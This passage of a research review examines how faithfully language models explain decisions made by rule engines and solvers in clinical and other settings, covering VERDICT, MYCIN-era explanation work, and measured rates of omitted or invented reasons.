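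Another way to limit the model is to have it polish a template's output instead of writing from scratch. Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI*, used this method to write exam questions from ontologies, including one of diseases. A program called DeepOnto first turns each formal definition into words using fixed patterns. In a step the researchers call smoothing, GPT-4.1 then receives both the stiff wording and the formal definition, and rewrites the wording to read well.

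Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the disease answers for faithfulness to the ontology and gave them an average of 4.80 out of 5. That is encouraging, but a good grade can hide a change in meaning, as an example from materials science shows. DeepOnto produced "something that member of crystal", and GPT-4.1 rewrote it as "something that has some member that is a crystal". Read literally, the formal definition describes something that belongs to a crystal, but GPT-4.1's version describes something that a crystal belongs to. Vaidya and colleagues explain the definition the same way GPT-4.1 does, so perhaps the ontology's authors named the relation badly. But a model that repairs awkward wording has to interpret it, and in a clinical ontology it could just as easily reverse "caused by".

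### How VERDICT reaches and explains a decision

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, the fullest clinical example of a system in which an engine makes the decision and a language model writes the explanation. VERDICT matches patients to clinical trials using a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once.

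An invented trial, for example, requires an HbA1c of at least 8%, an eGFR of at least 30, no history of pancreatitis, and the ability to attend monthly visits. The metformin patient applies with an HbA1c of 9.4% and an eGFR of 27. The patient's record doesn't mention pancreatitis or whether the patient can travel to the visits. By policy, the hospital treats an unmentioned diagnosis as absent and unmentioned practical matters as unknown.

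1. A language model turns the trial's criteria into formal requirements and looks for each one in the record. It labels the HbA1c and eGFR as observed. It labels the absence of pancreatitis as imputed, which means that a policy supplied the value. The monthly visits remain unresolved.
2. The solver tests whether the requirements and the patient's known values can all be true. An eGFR of 27 conflicts with a minimum of 30, so the patient is ineligible. The solver keeps a trace of how it got there.
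3. A related solver holds the requirements fixed and gives up as few of the patient's values as it can until everything fits. Here it gives up only the eGFR.
4. The program reads from that solution what it had to suppose about anything unresolved, in this case that the patient can attend every month. VERDICT's designers call these suppositions assumptions.
5. The program also searches in the opposite direction, for the fewest changes that would make an eligible patient ineligible. It finds nothing to change here because the patient is already ineligible.
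6. The changes that would reverse the actual decision become the pivotal conditions. For this patient, the only one is the eGFR.
7. A language model writes the explanation from the requirements, the labelled values, the decision, the trace, the assumptions and the pivotal conditions. For a number, it reports the trial's requirement (at least 30) and not whatever value the solver happened to try.

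A list of pivotal conditions can protect against one of the most important omissions, leaving out a second ground for the advice. Both the eGFR and the angiogram would have to change to reverse the original advice to withhold metformin, so the list would include both, and a writer who received it would not miss the second for lack of information.

Counterfactuals give less protection when the patient is eligible. A patient who meets all four of the trial's requirements would become ineligible by failing any one of them. The solver returns only one smallest change that would reverse the decision, so it might name the HbA1c requirement and leave out the other three, which matter just as much.

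The list of assumptions can also be too long. If a trial accepts either a scan or a biopsy and the record contains the scan, the biopsy makes no difference, but the solver still assigns it a value and lists it as an assumption. VERDICT's designers call such entries inert. A model that writes up every item on the list will present some inert entries as if they mattered.

The final text uses only part of this material. It describes the assumptions if the patient is eligible and the pivotal conditions if not. The explanation of the metformin patient's rejection would include the eGFR but might omit the monthly visits.

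### How well VERDICT decides

The researchers tested VERDICT on two sets of short, invented patient records. They measured accuracy with F1, a score that balances missed patients against wrongly accepted ones and has a maximum of 1. The first set had 552 patient-trial pairs. A panel of GPT-5 prompts produced the reference answers, which a clinician partly checked. VERDICT with GPT-4.1 scored 0.900, compared with 0.884 for the best system in which GPT-4.1 made the decision itself. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 0.754 and 0.691.

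The second set, from a 2021 competition called TREC, had 363 pairs and official human judgements. VERDICT scored between 0.738 and 0.828 depending on the language model, 0.05 to 0.10 above the best system that decided without a solver. These models are all old, and stronger ones might narrow the gap.

The solver alone does not account for the gain. An earlier solver-based system, adapted to the same task, scored only 0.470 to 0.700. It had no explicit policy for missing information, which VERDICT's designers think made much of the difference.

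Language models had trouble following policies. In one test, researchers gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini the verified facts for each case and filled in the missing values condition by condition, so the models had only to draw the conclusion. They reached the decision that the policy required in 71% to 81% of cases, while a solver with the same values reaches it every time. This is perhaps the best clinical evidence for keeping the decision away from the model that writes the text.

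### Whether the stated reasons control the decision

VERDICT's designers also tested whether a system's stated reasons for rejecting a patient were the ones that mattered. One model edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and another checked that the edit was sensible. The designers then ran the system again. If the stated reasons were complete, the patient should have become eligible.

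When all the stated reasons for a rejection were removed together, systems that explained their own decisions often rejected the patient again. The share of decisions that changed to eligible ranged from 26.6% to 65.0%. Explicitly asking a model to list everything that would have to change raised its share only from 48.9% to 57.7%. Removing all the stated reasons together avoids the weakness in Bolla and colleagues' method. A patient who is still ineligible must have been rejected for an unstated reason, unless the system is inconsistent or the edit went wrong.

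VERDICT's rate is 100% by construction when the formal values are changed directly. When the researchers instead edited the written record and reran the whole system, the rate was 84.3%. The remaining failures may come from poor edits or from the model misreading the edited record, rather than from false reasons.

The 84.3% is itself uncertain. A clinician reviewed 15 of VERDICT's edited records and judged only 7 of them valid. In 4 of those 7, the decision changed. For the other systems, the clinician accepted most of the edits, and the decision changed in 50% to 62% of the accepted ones. These samples are too small to rank the systems. After adjusting for the clinician's findings, the researchers put VERDICT's rate at 80.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 95%. (Whether a patient could act on such a reason is a separate matter.)

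### What the clinician preferred

In another comparison, a clinician read pairs of explanations for the same patient and trial without knowing which system had produced each one. The clinician read 16 pairs for each of two rival systems, ZSPM and LLMMatch, each of which produced both the decision and the explanation. ZSPM assesses the criteria one by one, and LLMMatch uses a single carefully tuned prompt.

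| Rival | VERDICT preferred | Tie | Rival preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSPM | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| LLMMatch | 11 | 2 | 3 |

The clinician also gave VERDICT higher average ratings for completeness, how easily a reader could trace claims to the patient's chart, and usefulness in deciding what to do next. The reviewing clinicians were co-authors of the study, which is a reason for some caution even though the texts were anonymous.

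The sample deliberately included cases that VERDICT got wrong. In four comparisons with ZSPM, only ZSPM's decision matched the reference answer. The clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation in three of them and called the fourth a tie. An explanation of a wrong decision can still be useful, especially if it shows what the system assumed. But these results also mean that a clinician's preference is weak evidence that a decision is correct, and no better evidence that the text matches the trace.

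The study didn't compare VERDICT's explanations with a template filled from the same trace, so it doesn't show what the language model adds. The clinician may have liked the solver's lists of missing information and pivotal conditions, which a template could also print.

### Where the 59 disagreements came from

On the TREC set, VERDICT with GPT-5-mini disagreed with the official judgement in 59 of 363 cases. The researchers traced each one by hand.

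| Source of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| VERDICT filled in missing information differently from the judges | 31 |
| The judges rated a trial's relevance more broadly than strict eligibility | 14 |
| A language model misread a criterion | 10 |
| VERDICT enforced a practical condition that no chart could settle | 3 |
| The trial's list of inclusion criteria was missing | 1 |

The solver's logic caused none of the disagreements. More than half came from policy choices about how to treat a blank entry. A hospital that treats every unmentioned condition as failed will exclude patients with thin records, while one that leaves the question open will send more unsuitable patients to screening. The researchers could find the cause of each disagreement because VERDICT had kept the intermediate values. With a model that decides in a single step, they would have had to rely on the model's own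 explanation of its decision.

### What VERDICT's guarantee leaves out

VERDICT's designers prove that the decision, trace, assumptions and pivotal conditions are correct for the formal version of the trial and the patient. The proof does not cover the sentences that a model writes in step 7. The designers sensibly instruct the model to describe the solver's output without making a new decision, but the model may not comply.

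One published example concerns a ten-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnoea. The trial requires a stable medical history with no change in medicines that affect sleepiness. VERDICT's text lists this requirement as met but does not quote the chart, as it does for the entry above. Three other systems that read the same chart found no information about this. Further down, the same VERDICT text lists changes in such medicines among the things to confirm at the first visit.

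The text presents the same missing information as a finding in one place and as an open question in another. The model that extracted the facts may have recorded the history as stable, or the writing model may have stated an assumption as fact. A reader can't tell which from the explanation, and the formal guarantee doesn't prevent either error.

The second published example handles missing information better. A 65-year-old man had symptoms of a blood clot in the lung after a hip replacement, and the text states that the chart confirms only his age and sex. It lists 12 other things to check, including the diagnosis itself. The text still calls his age "decisive", although the decision depends at least as much on the 12 things that VERDICT treated as satisfied.

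### Errors before the engine runs

The guarantee also doesn't cover earlier mistakes, made when a language model extracts the facts and rules. VERDICT's designers had a separate model audit the translation of 348 criteria from 40 trials into formal requirements, and it judged 94.3% of them correct. The errors included misplaced brackets, mishandled negatives and omitted conditions. In at least four trials, the translation also lost one end of a range, so that "aged 18 to 65" became "aged at least 18". VERDICT would accept a 70-year-old for such a trial, and its explanation that the patient met the age requirement would be faithful to the incorrect rule.

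The facts extracted about the patient can also be wrong. For about 27% of the pairs in the first test set, the values extracted from the record contradicted one another, and a model had to reread the record to repair them. Those records were typically only 440 characters long. Real hospital notes are far longer and often contain contradictions themselves, so extraction is likely to be harder in practice.

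Lu and colleagues tested how much a rule executor depends on its inputs by leaving MedDEx's executor unchanged and making its inputs progressively worse. The executor followed its rules perfectly throughout. It chose the same scenario as the clinicians' plans 67.0% of the time when given structured facts and a cancer stage computed by rules, but only 24.7% of the time when given a free-text summary and a cancer stage guessed by the model.

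Sometimes a language model also writes the rules. In MedDEx, coding assistants drafted the rules, and the researchers tested and reviewed them before freezing them for the experiments. *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (Gemou and Lamprou, 2025) describes McCoy, a student project that went further. A language model turned medical texts into diagnostic rules, and a solver applied them to each patient's symptoms. In a small public dataset, McCoy identified 95% of chickenpox cases and all cases of pneumonia and the common cold.

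McCoy explains a diagnosis by printing the solver's own tree, without a model to write it up. The tree for one patient with chickenpox includes a high fever, which it derives from a mild fever, which it derives in turn from a loss of appetite. The model supplied these rules when prompted for ones that link one symptom to another. A doctor who sees the tree can object at once that a loss of appetite does not imply a high fever. A fluent paragraph that gave "itching, fatigue and high fever" as the reasons for the diagnosis would match the solver's conclusions, but it would omit the inference that a doctor most needs to question.

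The need to catch extraction errors is a strong argument for giving the model the full derivation and asking it to keep the source of each fact. In VERDICT, every formal condition links to the trial text it came from, and each observed value comes with the supporting words from the chart. An explanation that quotes those words lets the reader check for extraction errors. A smooth paraphrase removes that check, even when it is accurate.

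### Tests of the written explanations

The clinical systems differ in what their writing models receive, and the researchers have mostly tested something other than whether each sentence matches it.

| System | What the writing model receives | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | Requirements, labelled patient values, decision, trace, assumptions and pivotal conditions | Accuracy of decisions, effect of changing the stated reasons, and a clinician's ratings of the text |
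| MedDEx | Patient record, extracted facts and the guideline text for the permitted treatments | Accuracy of decisions and agreement with reference treatment plans |
| NEURON | Influence of each input on a statistical prediction, ontology structure, clinical notes and reference knowledge | Accuracy of predictions and scores for the quality of the explanation |
| Proposed writer for the CKG diagnostic program | A structured record of the diagnosis and a fixed report format | Nothing yet, since it is only a proposal |

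VERDICT comes closest, because the clinician rated whether claims could be traced to the chart or to a stated policy. The average rating was 5.00 out of 5 in one set of 16 cases and 4.81 in the other. But the clinician compared the text with the chart and the trial criteria, so a text could earn full marks and still leave out a step that the solver used.

A direct test would need few new tools. VERDICT already labels every criterion as satisfied, violated or deferred, so someone could count the labels that are omitted or contradicted in a sample of its explanations. The sleep apnoea example suggests that they would find some.

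## The case that retelling the rules does not explain the decision

An explanation can match the derivation at every step and still not tell a doctor why R1 exists. The rule sets an eGFR limit for metformin but does not include the medical reason for it. According to this objection, the medical reason behind a rule is part of explaining the decision. If so, a language model that adds the medical reason may be improving the explanation.

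### What MYCIN's rules left out

The objection grew out of William Clancey's attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN. He built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on MYCIN's rules, expecting that rules taken from experts would make sense to students. Clancey (1983) reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN's explanations helped students surprisingly little.

One rule in MYCIN barred tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule contained only the age and the prohibition. MYCIN could apply the rule without the reasoning behind it, because that reasoning is the same for every child. Clancey found that experts mostly had not worked through such reasoning and then removed it, although researchers' common term for these rules, "compiled", suggests they had. Physicians asked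 to justify rules they believed and followed very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively.

The missing reason matters most when a doctor is deciding whether to break the rule. Clancey gives the example of a child whose infection might be fatal. A doctor who knows the rule protects teeth may prescribe tetracycline anyway, but one who has only the rule can't tell whether the drug might do worse harm than the infection.

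*Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a similar gap. For *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in the blood, MYCIN's first choices all paired carbenicillin with a second antibiotic, such as gentamicin. The rule did not include the fact that the two drugs strengthen each other's effect, so a novice could read an accurate account of the rule and still not know why one drug was not enough.

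Other rules mixed medical evidence with instructions for running the program. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, take apart a rule that gave some evidence for pneumococcus, a bacterium, if five conditions held:

- The infection is meningitis.
- The meningitis is bacterial.
- Only circumstantial evidence is available.
- The patient is at least 17.
- The patient is an alcoholic.

Of the rule's five conditions, only alcoholism points to pneumococcus in particular. The conditions about meningitis make the program settle general questions before specific ones. The condition about circumstantial evidence separates this rule from a companion rule that gives alcoholism less weight when a laboratory has seen organisms. The age condition stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. A sound and complete retelling would list all five conditions in the same way, and so present being 17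 as a reason to suspect pneumococcus. It would also omit the causal explanation that alcoholics may breathe in their own secretions and carry organisms from the mouth to the lungs.

Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. The program tried rules in numerical order, which depended only on when someone had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, that was because rule 535 came before rule 543. A language model could easily invent a clinical reason for that order.

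Retelling the certainty figures can introduce a similar mistake. Clancey explains that the figures in MYCIN's causal rules generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. Rewriting ".3" as "a 30% chance" would give the figure a meaning the rule's author did not intend.

### Programs that kept their reasons

NEOMYCIN, a reorganised version of MYCIN, stored these kinds of knowledge separately. It had a hierarchy of diseases, causal rules, and rules for everyday facts such as the one about children and alcohol. Its strategy was in metarules, which are rules about what to do next. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, count 74 metarules serving 30 tasks, none of which mentions medicine.

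When NEOMYCIN asked whether a patient called Mary had recently been in hospital, the user could type WHY. MYCIN would have answered with the rule it was trying to apply. NEOMYCIN answered that it was completing the diagnostic information by reviewing her medical history in general, and that some general questions remained. This explanation was faithful to the program's strategy because it came from the metarules that had chosen the question. Where the program's control was still written in ordinary code, the team could not explain it adequately, so they rewrote two low-level functions as tasks.

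The answers still did not give causes. NEOMYCIN's explanation for its question about fever was that "Fever is strongly associated with infection", which is true but gives no mechanism. Hasling and colleagues left the justifications for the metarules themselves to future work.

William Swartout worked on the medical reasons directly, using a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, describes informal trials in which medical students and fellows asked questions aloud as they used it. One wanted to know why the program was recommending a temporary reduction. Swartout had to answer in person that surgery was coming and could make the patient more sensitive to the drug. The program could only translate its own code, which produced lines such as "I set the factor of reduction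 due to hypercalcemia to 0.75". (Hypercalcemia is too much calcium in the blood.)

The replacement, described by Swartout (1983) in *XPLAIN*, used software to write the advice program and kept a record of how it did so. The software worked from two bodies of knowledge:

- A domain model held medical facts. High calcium, low potassium and digitalis can each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its rhythm, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance.
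- Domain principles held methods. One was that if a finding and a drug can both cause the same dangerous change, a patient with that finding should get less of the drug.

To apply this principle, the software searched the model for findings that matched it. It found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a check for each into the advice program. When a user asked why the program requested a potassium level, XPLAIN looked up the match and printed the causal chain, followed by the instruction to reduce the dose.

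XPLAIN used the medical reason to build the program. If someone deleted the link between calcium and heart rhythm and ran the software again, the calcium check would disappear. XPLAIN's explanation could therefore be true of both the program and the heart, provided that the model was correct. However, a developer supplied any numerical weights the program needed, so XPLAIN could justify a reduction but presumably not its exact size.

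Wallis and Shortliffe addressed a different problem, that some readers need reasons that others find unnecessary. Their prototype stored a network of causes, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. A user at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones was told that it raises blood calcium, which causes stones. At level 6, the explanation had five causal links and included the cells that break down bone.

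The program used complexity and importance scores, which people had assigned to each concept, to choose which steps to show. When it skipped a step, it joined the neighbouring ones with a broader statement. The short answer therefore omitted steps but added nothing to the network. If the builders did not want to split a rule into smaller steps, they could store a short written justification with it.

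### When a language model adds the reason

Most of the rule engines in the earlier sections have no such store, so when a language model adds "because of the risk of lactic acidosis" to the metformin advice, the reason comes from its training.

On a strict view, that clause is an invented justification even if the pharmacology is sound, since "because" implies that the engine's decision depended on acidosis. The engine never checked for acidosis, and R1 would still fire if a blood test showed no sign of it.

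The clause would also sound just as convincing if the rule were wrong. If someone mistyped R1's limit as 60, the engine would withhold metformin from a patient with an eGFR of 55, and the model could add the same remark about acidosis, giving the doctor a medical argument for a typing error. An explanation that gave only "eGFR is 55, below the limit of 60" would make the error easier to see.

On the permissive view, the model has supplied what the rules left out. Researchers held a version of this view long before language models. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that a trace suits the engineers who maintain a system, but that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning and add information. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, says that human experts do much the same. They remember part of how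 they reached a conclusion and fill in the rest from other knowledge, such as textbooks. Wick suggests that this freedom may be partly why people explain things well.

Wick also thinks the rules themselves can benefit, because trying to justify one may reveal exceptions that nobody had noticed. That is a fair answer to the problem of the mistyped limit, if the writer is willing to report that no justification can be found. A language model told to explain the advice may produce a justification anyway. Wick also asks that the connections in the rebuilt account be "plausible", and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. Wick even allows the explanation to substitute simpler reasoning when the real reasoning would be too hard for the reader.

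A middle course keeps the medicine but takes it out of the "because". It rests on a distinction that Wick draws between explaining something in the world, such as how the heart works, and explaining the steps behind a decision. Southwick similarly separates scientific explanation from the explanation of a system's reasoning. For the metformin patient, the text might read:

> The engine withheld metformin because the patient's eGFR is 27, below the limit of 30, and because the patient will receive contrast tomorrow. Section 4 of the hospital metformin guideline says that metformin can build up and cause lactic acidosis when the kidneys work poorly, but the engine did not use this information.

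The guideline is invented, but a real system would need to name an actual guideline. A reader can then see which statements to check against the trace and which to check against the source.

### Three added reasons

The three views lead to different conclusions when the added reason changes. Suppose the hospital's records show that R1's author wrote it to prevent lactic acidosis.

| Added reason | Strict view | Permissive view | Middle course |
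|---|---|---|---|
| "Because metformin can build up and cause lactic acidosis": true, and why the author wrote R1 | Reject | Accept | Print as background, with its source |
| "Because metformin can upset the stomach": true, but not why | Reject | Accept | Print only as general information about the drug, if at all |
| "Because metformin damages the kidneys": false | Reject | Reject, if someone notices | Reject, unless a bad source supports it |

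The strict view leaves lactic acidosis out of the explanation, but a doctor considering an exception to R1 needs to know what the rule is for, just as with tetracycline. Under the strict view, an explanation could include this reason if the system, like XPLAIN, kept it in a record of how the program was built. The text would still have to distinguish why people wrote the rule from why it fired for this patient.

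The stomach upset is the hardest case for the permissive view. The statement about the drug is true, but a patient who has never had stomach trouble might reasonably decide that the advice doesn't apply and keep taking the tablets. Labelling the statement as background helps only a little, because readers will assume that anything printed beside the advice is relevant to it.

The digitalis program shows how similar a program's actual reason for a decision can be to the medically correct one. Its original version treated thyroid function and advanced age as factors that increased patients' sensitivity to the drug. Swartout later concluded that they tend to act by weakening the kidneys, which slows the removal of digitalis from the body. Either account would support a lower dose. But a doctor who had already lowered the dose for poor kidney function would need to know which account the program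 used, to avoid lowering it again for the same problem.

All three views require rejecting the claim about kidney damage, but only the strict view lets a reader reject it without knowing any medicine. The claim is easy to believe because the advice does concern metformin and the kidneys. The permissive view requires someone to know that it is false, and the middle course requires someone to look for a source, which could also be wrong. Clancey mentions that medical students long learned to think of "bacteria eating glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited that account. It remains a good memory aid, so a tutor might still use it, but an explanation of a patient's diagnosis should not offer it as the cause.

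The middle course handles these cases best if the hospital knows why each rule exists. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether acidosis or an upset stomach is the reason for the rule, since the statements about both are true and a source could support either. The strict view is then the safer default, and a doctor who wants the pharmacology can look it up.

### What a knowledge base would have to store

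An added reason can be checked only if each rule has a sourced rationale that software can find. An entry for R1, with invented details, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule and version | R1, version 3 (limit 30) |
| Reason | The kidneys remove metformin; if they work poorly, it can build up and cause lactic acidosis |
| Kind of reason | Cause |
| Source | Hospital metformin guideline, 2025 edition, section 4 |
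| Reason for the threshold | Copied from the guideline; no further reason recorded |
| Known exceptions | None recorded |
| Author and date | The pharmacist who wrote R1, on the day of writing |

How much explanation a rule needs depends on the kind of reason behind it. Clancey sorted the justifications for MYCIN's rules into identifying properties, causes, facts about the world and medical definitions. "A male patient is not pregnant" is a fact about the world and needs no further explanation. A causal rule needs its mechanism explained, but somebody has to decide where to stop. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue down to chemical bonding. Clancey suggests stopping at an idea the reader already knows, and most people are satisfied to learn that the drug discolours teeth.

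The threshold has its own field because the reason for a rule may not explain the number in it. Lactic acidosis explains why poor kidney function counts against metformin, but not why the limit is 30 rather than 35. A model that wrote "below 30, metformin causes lactic acidosis" would misrepresent the cut-off as a biological fact.

The version number is there because a stored rationale, like a template, can go out of date when the rule changes. The software could then mark the rationale as unreviewed until a pharmacist checks it again.

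With such entries, a checker would compare each reason in the model's text that is missing from the derivation with the rationales of the rules that fired. If R1's entry contains the reason, the text may give it as the recorded purpose of R1. If only a general drug reference contains it, the text may present it only as background. If no approved source contains it, the software should remove it or send it to a person. The checker has to look up each rule separately because a sound reason for suggesting insulin is not a reason for withholding metformin.

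Filling in the entries would take a lot of work. Rebuilding MYCIN's rules as NEOMYCIN took many hours with the original authors, who had to help work out what each condition was for. Rules taken from a published guideline should be easier, because the guideline may give its reasons, and MedDEx already attaches guideline text to the treatments its rules permit. The entries could also help with maintenance. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) is about using them to find which items in a knowledge base caused a failure.

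For some old rules, nobody will remember the reason. The physicians who could not justify rules they followed every day would have struggled to complete this table, and might have guessed if pressed. The entry for such a rule should read "reason unknown", because a rationale invented years later would pass the check as easily as the real one.

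## What language models leave out, add or change, and how often

Besides giving a false or misplaced reason, a language model retelling a derivation can omit a reason, turn a suggestion into an order, or report a blank entry as a finding. Researchers have measured some of these errors, mostly outside medicine, and several experiments found more omissions than inventions.

### Seven kinds of error

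For the metformin patient, the errors could look like this.

| Error | Faulty sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented justification | "Stop metformin because your eGFR is 27 and you are over 75." | No rule mentions age |
| Omitted condition or second reason | "Stop metformin because of the contrast tomorrow." | The eGFR bars metformin too, and will still do so after the scan |
| Lost exception | "We suggest insulin to everyone who stops metformin with an HbA1c of 9% or more." | R4 excludes patients with a recorded contraindication |
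| Default assumption stated as fact | "You have no contraindication to insulin." | The record is only silent |
| Changed threshold or connective | "Your kidney result and the contrast together rule out metformin." | R3 needs only one of the two |
| Changed strength | "You must start insulin." | R4 only suggests it |
| Different reasons on repeated runs | "Stop metformin because of your kidneys" in one draft, and "because of the scan" in the next | Both drafts come from the same derivation |

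The changed connective is easy to miss because the sentence mentions both grounds and gets both facts right. But it could lead a patient to restart metformin too early, just as omitting the eGFR could. When reasons differ between runs, each draft may be sound, but it is a problem if two doctors compare them and conclude that the engine decided on different grounds.

Few experiments sort errors this way. In most, people rate a text for accuracy or coverage, or count the items it leaves out and adds.

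### A condition lost from four sentences

The closest match to a clinical rule engine whose decisions are explained by a language model comes from finance. Researchers at the Bank of Italy and several universities use Vadalog, a reasoning system that applies if-then rules to databases, to work out which companies control which others. *Please, Vadalog, tell me why*, by Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, describes a 2024 demonstration in which the software puts each step of a derivation into a stock sentence of the form "Since …, then …". The software then prompts Llama 2-70B, a language model from 2023, to write "a more readable version" of these sentences.

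In their example, company A owns 56% of company B, and B owns 62% of company C. Under the rules, a company controls another if it controls more than half of the shares, including those held by companies it already controls. The derivation therefore checks that 56% is more than half, which gives A control of B, and that 62% is more than half, which gives A control of C. The four stock sentences include both checks, but Llama 2's version omits the first and says only that A's 56% "translates to" control of B.

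Readers can guess the missing test here because the same limit appears two sentences later. They could not guess it from "an eGFR of 27 means a kidney bar", which leaves out the limit of 30. Baldazzi and colleagues call the rewritten reports highly accurate but give no count of errors, and one example isn't enough to estimate an error rate. The example does show that a model can drop a condition from a very short derivation when asked only to improve the wording.

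*Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models and Ontological Reasoning* (2024), a longer account of the same work, includes a rule that depends on missing information. The rule accepts a trader's order if the database does not list the market as closed at that time. The database lists a closure at time 5 but none at time 1, when a trader places an order, so the rule accepts the order. In describing this rule, the researchers write that the market "is open". That wording is harmless if the database lists every closure, but a patient's record does not list every contraindication. Since even people who know the logic well change the wording this way, it would not be surprising if models that learned from human prose did too.

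Most of the same group later stopped using the model to choose what an explanation includes. In *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, Colombo, Baldazzi and colleagues (2024) analyse the rules in advance to find a finite set of patterns in which they can combine, and the software builds its explanations from those patterns. This partly addresses the complaint about stiff prose, because a pattern can cover several connected rules where an ordinary template covers one. Colombo and colleagues report that the explanations were comparable in quality to text by language models. They also guarantee that the explanations are correct and complete, whereas model-written ones "may suffer from critical omissions". They wanted to protect confidentiality too, because a bank may not be able to send its data to an outside company's model.

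### Models prefer the steps nearest the conclusion

If the content of an explanation isn't fixed in advance, the model has to choose which steps to include. *ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2025) tested how nine models choose, using 150 finished proofs from automated reasoners, 50 each on cell biology, recipes and drone flights. The biology and recipe proofs are chains of definitions, like those an ontology reasoner produces from SNOMED CT. The drone proofs use a temporal logic, whose rules also state when something is true, for example that a rotor has been damaged for the past two seconds.

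Each model and each of two graduate students picked up to three key steps, summarised the proof, and wrote a short message for a particular reader, such as a drone pilot. The researchers measured how far each chosen step lay from the final conclusion, on a scale from 0 (the conclusion itself) to 1 (the most distant starting facts). The students' choices averaged about 0.4, and at least 0.5 for drones. Most models chose steps much closer to the conclusion, and three of them sometimes chose the conclusion itself as a key step.

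In one drone proof, a damaged rotor and an imbalance lead to a warning of damage, then to a general warning, and finally to "warning level 5". The human-written message to the pilot was that a propeller had detached and the drone was unbalanced. SmolLM3-3B, a small model, wrote that a warning of drone damage had triggered a warning, which had triggered level 5. Everything in the model's message was true of the proof, but it left out the propeller.

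In the metformin derivation, the suggestion of insulin would score 0, the advice to withhold metformin 0.5, and the two reasons for withholding it, the kidneys and the contrast, 1 each. A model with the same preference would write "We suggest insulin because you are stopping metformin" and leave out both reasons.

Five people rated the texts of four models and the students. The averages below are out of 5.

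| Writer | Summary: coverage | Summary: faithfulness | Message: coverage | Message: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.47 | 4.96 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.60 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 4.24 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 4.63 | 3.86 | 4.19 | 4.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.46 | 4.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.65 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 3.67 |

Llama-3.3-70B wrote the most faithful messages of any model but covered the least, because it wrote very little. One entire message was "Cell derivation from Mus musculus". Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly described two classes as "equivalent" when the proof showed only that one was part of the other. In a clinical explanation, the same error would turn "every amoxicillin tablet contains a penicillin" into "amoxicillin tablets and penicillin products are the same thing".

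The coverage scores for messages are generous, because a message needed only the main conclusion and one main reason for full coverage. A text that gave the metformin patient only the contrast as a reason would pass. Messages were also supposed to stay within about 20 words, which forces some omissions, although the students had the same limit.

An expert also rated messages for 20 drone cases in which the models had picked steps near the conclusion. Average appropriateness scores ranged from 2.5 to 4.2 out of 5, depending on the model and prompt. The weaker messages often quoted the warning level and left out one or more causes. The students never chose a step about the warning level in the 50 drone proofs.

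In a 2026 follow-up, also called *ProofTeller*, Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues tested whether the model needs the full proof. They gave GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral-3.2-24B either the whole proof or only a minimal set of starting statements that implied the conclusion, and seven experts compared the resulting messages. For drones, the experts preferred the message based on the full proof in 82.5% of 40 comparisons. For recipes, they mostly saw no difference. For biology, they preferred the message based on the starting statements more often (45% against 17.5%).

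In one biology case, the message generated from the starting statements included glioblastoma, a type of brain tumour, but the message generated from the full proof included only "cancer models". Later steps of the proof had replaced the disease with a general class. A model given the metformin derivation could likewise write "kidney bar" and leave out the figure 27.

In one of the drone comparisons, the experts strongly preferred a message that blamed the risk of a crash on a rock ahead over one that mentioned both the rock and the drone's high speed. The crash warning presumably depended on the speed too, because every statement in a minimal set of starting statements is necessary. The experts may have preferred the less complete explanation because it was clearer, so their preferences may not show which explanation is more complete.

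### What a fixed sentence form prevents

The clearest test of templates comes from mathematics. Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, had GPT-4.1-mini put into words 1,242 steps from proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In some runs, the model filled slots in a template chosen for that kind of step, such as "By using [theorems], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]". In others, it wrote freely from examples. The researchers also varied whether the prompt included plain-language descriptions of the theorems involved. One of them graded every sentence.

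| Prompt | Correct | Wrong information | Too little information | Unnecessary content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and library | 89.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Templates only | 83.1% | 8.1% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Library only | 54.0% | 2.5% | 18.8% | 24.4% |
| Neither | 53.2% | 3.5% | 18.4% | 24.5% |

(In the remaining cases, less than 1% each time, the model left code in the sentence.)

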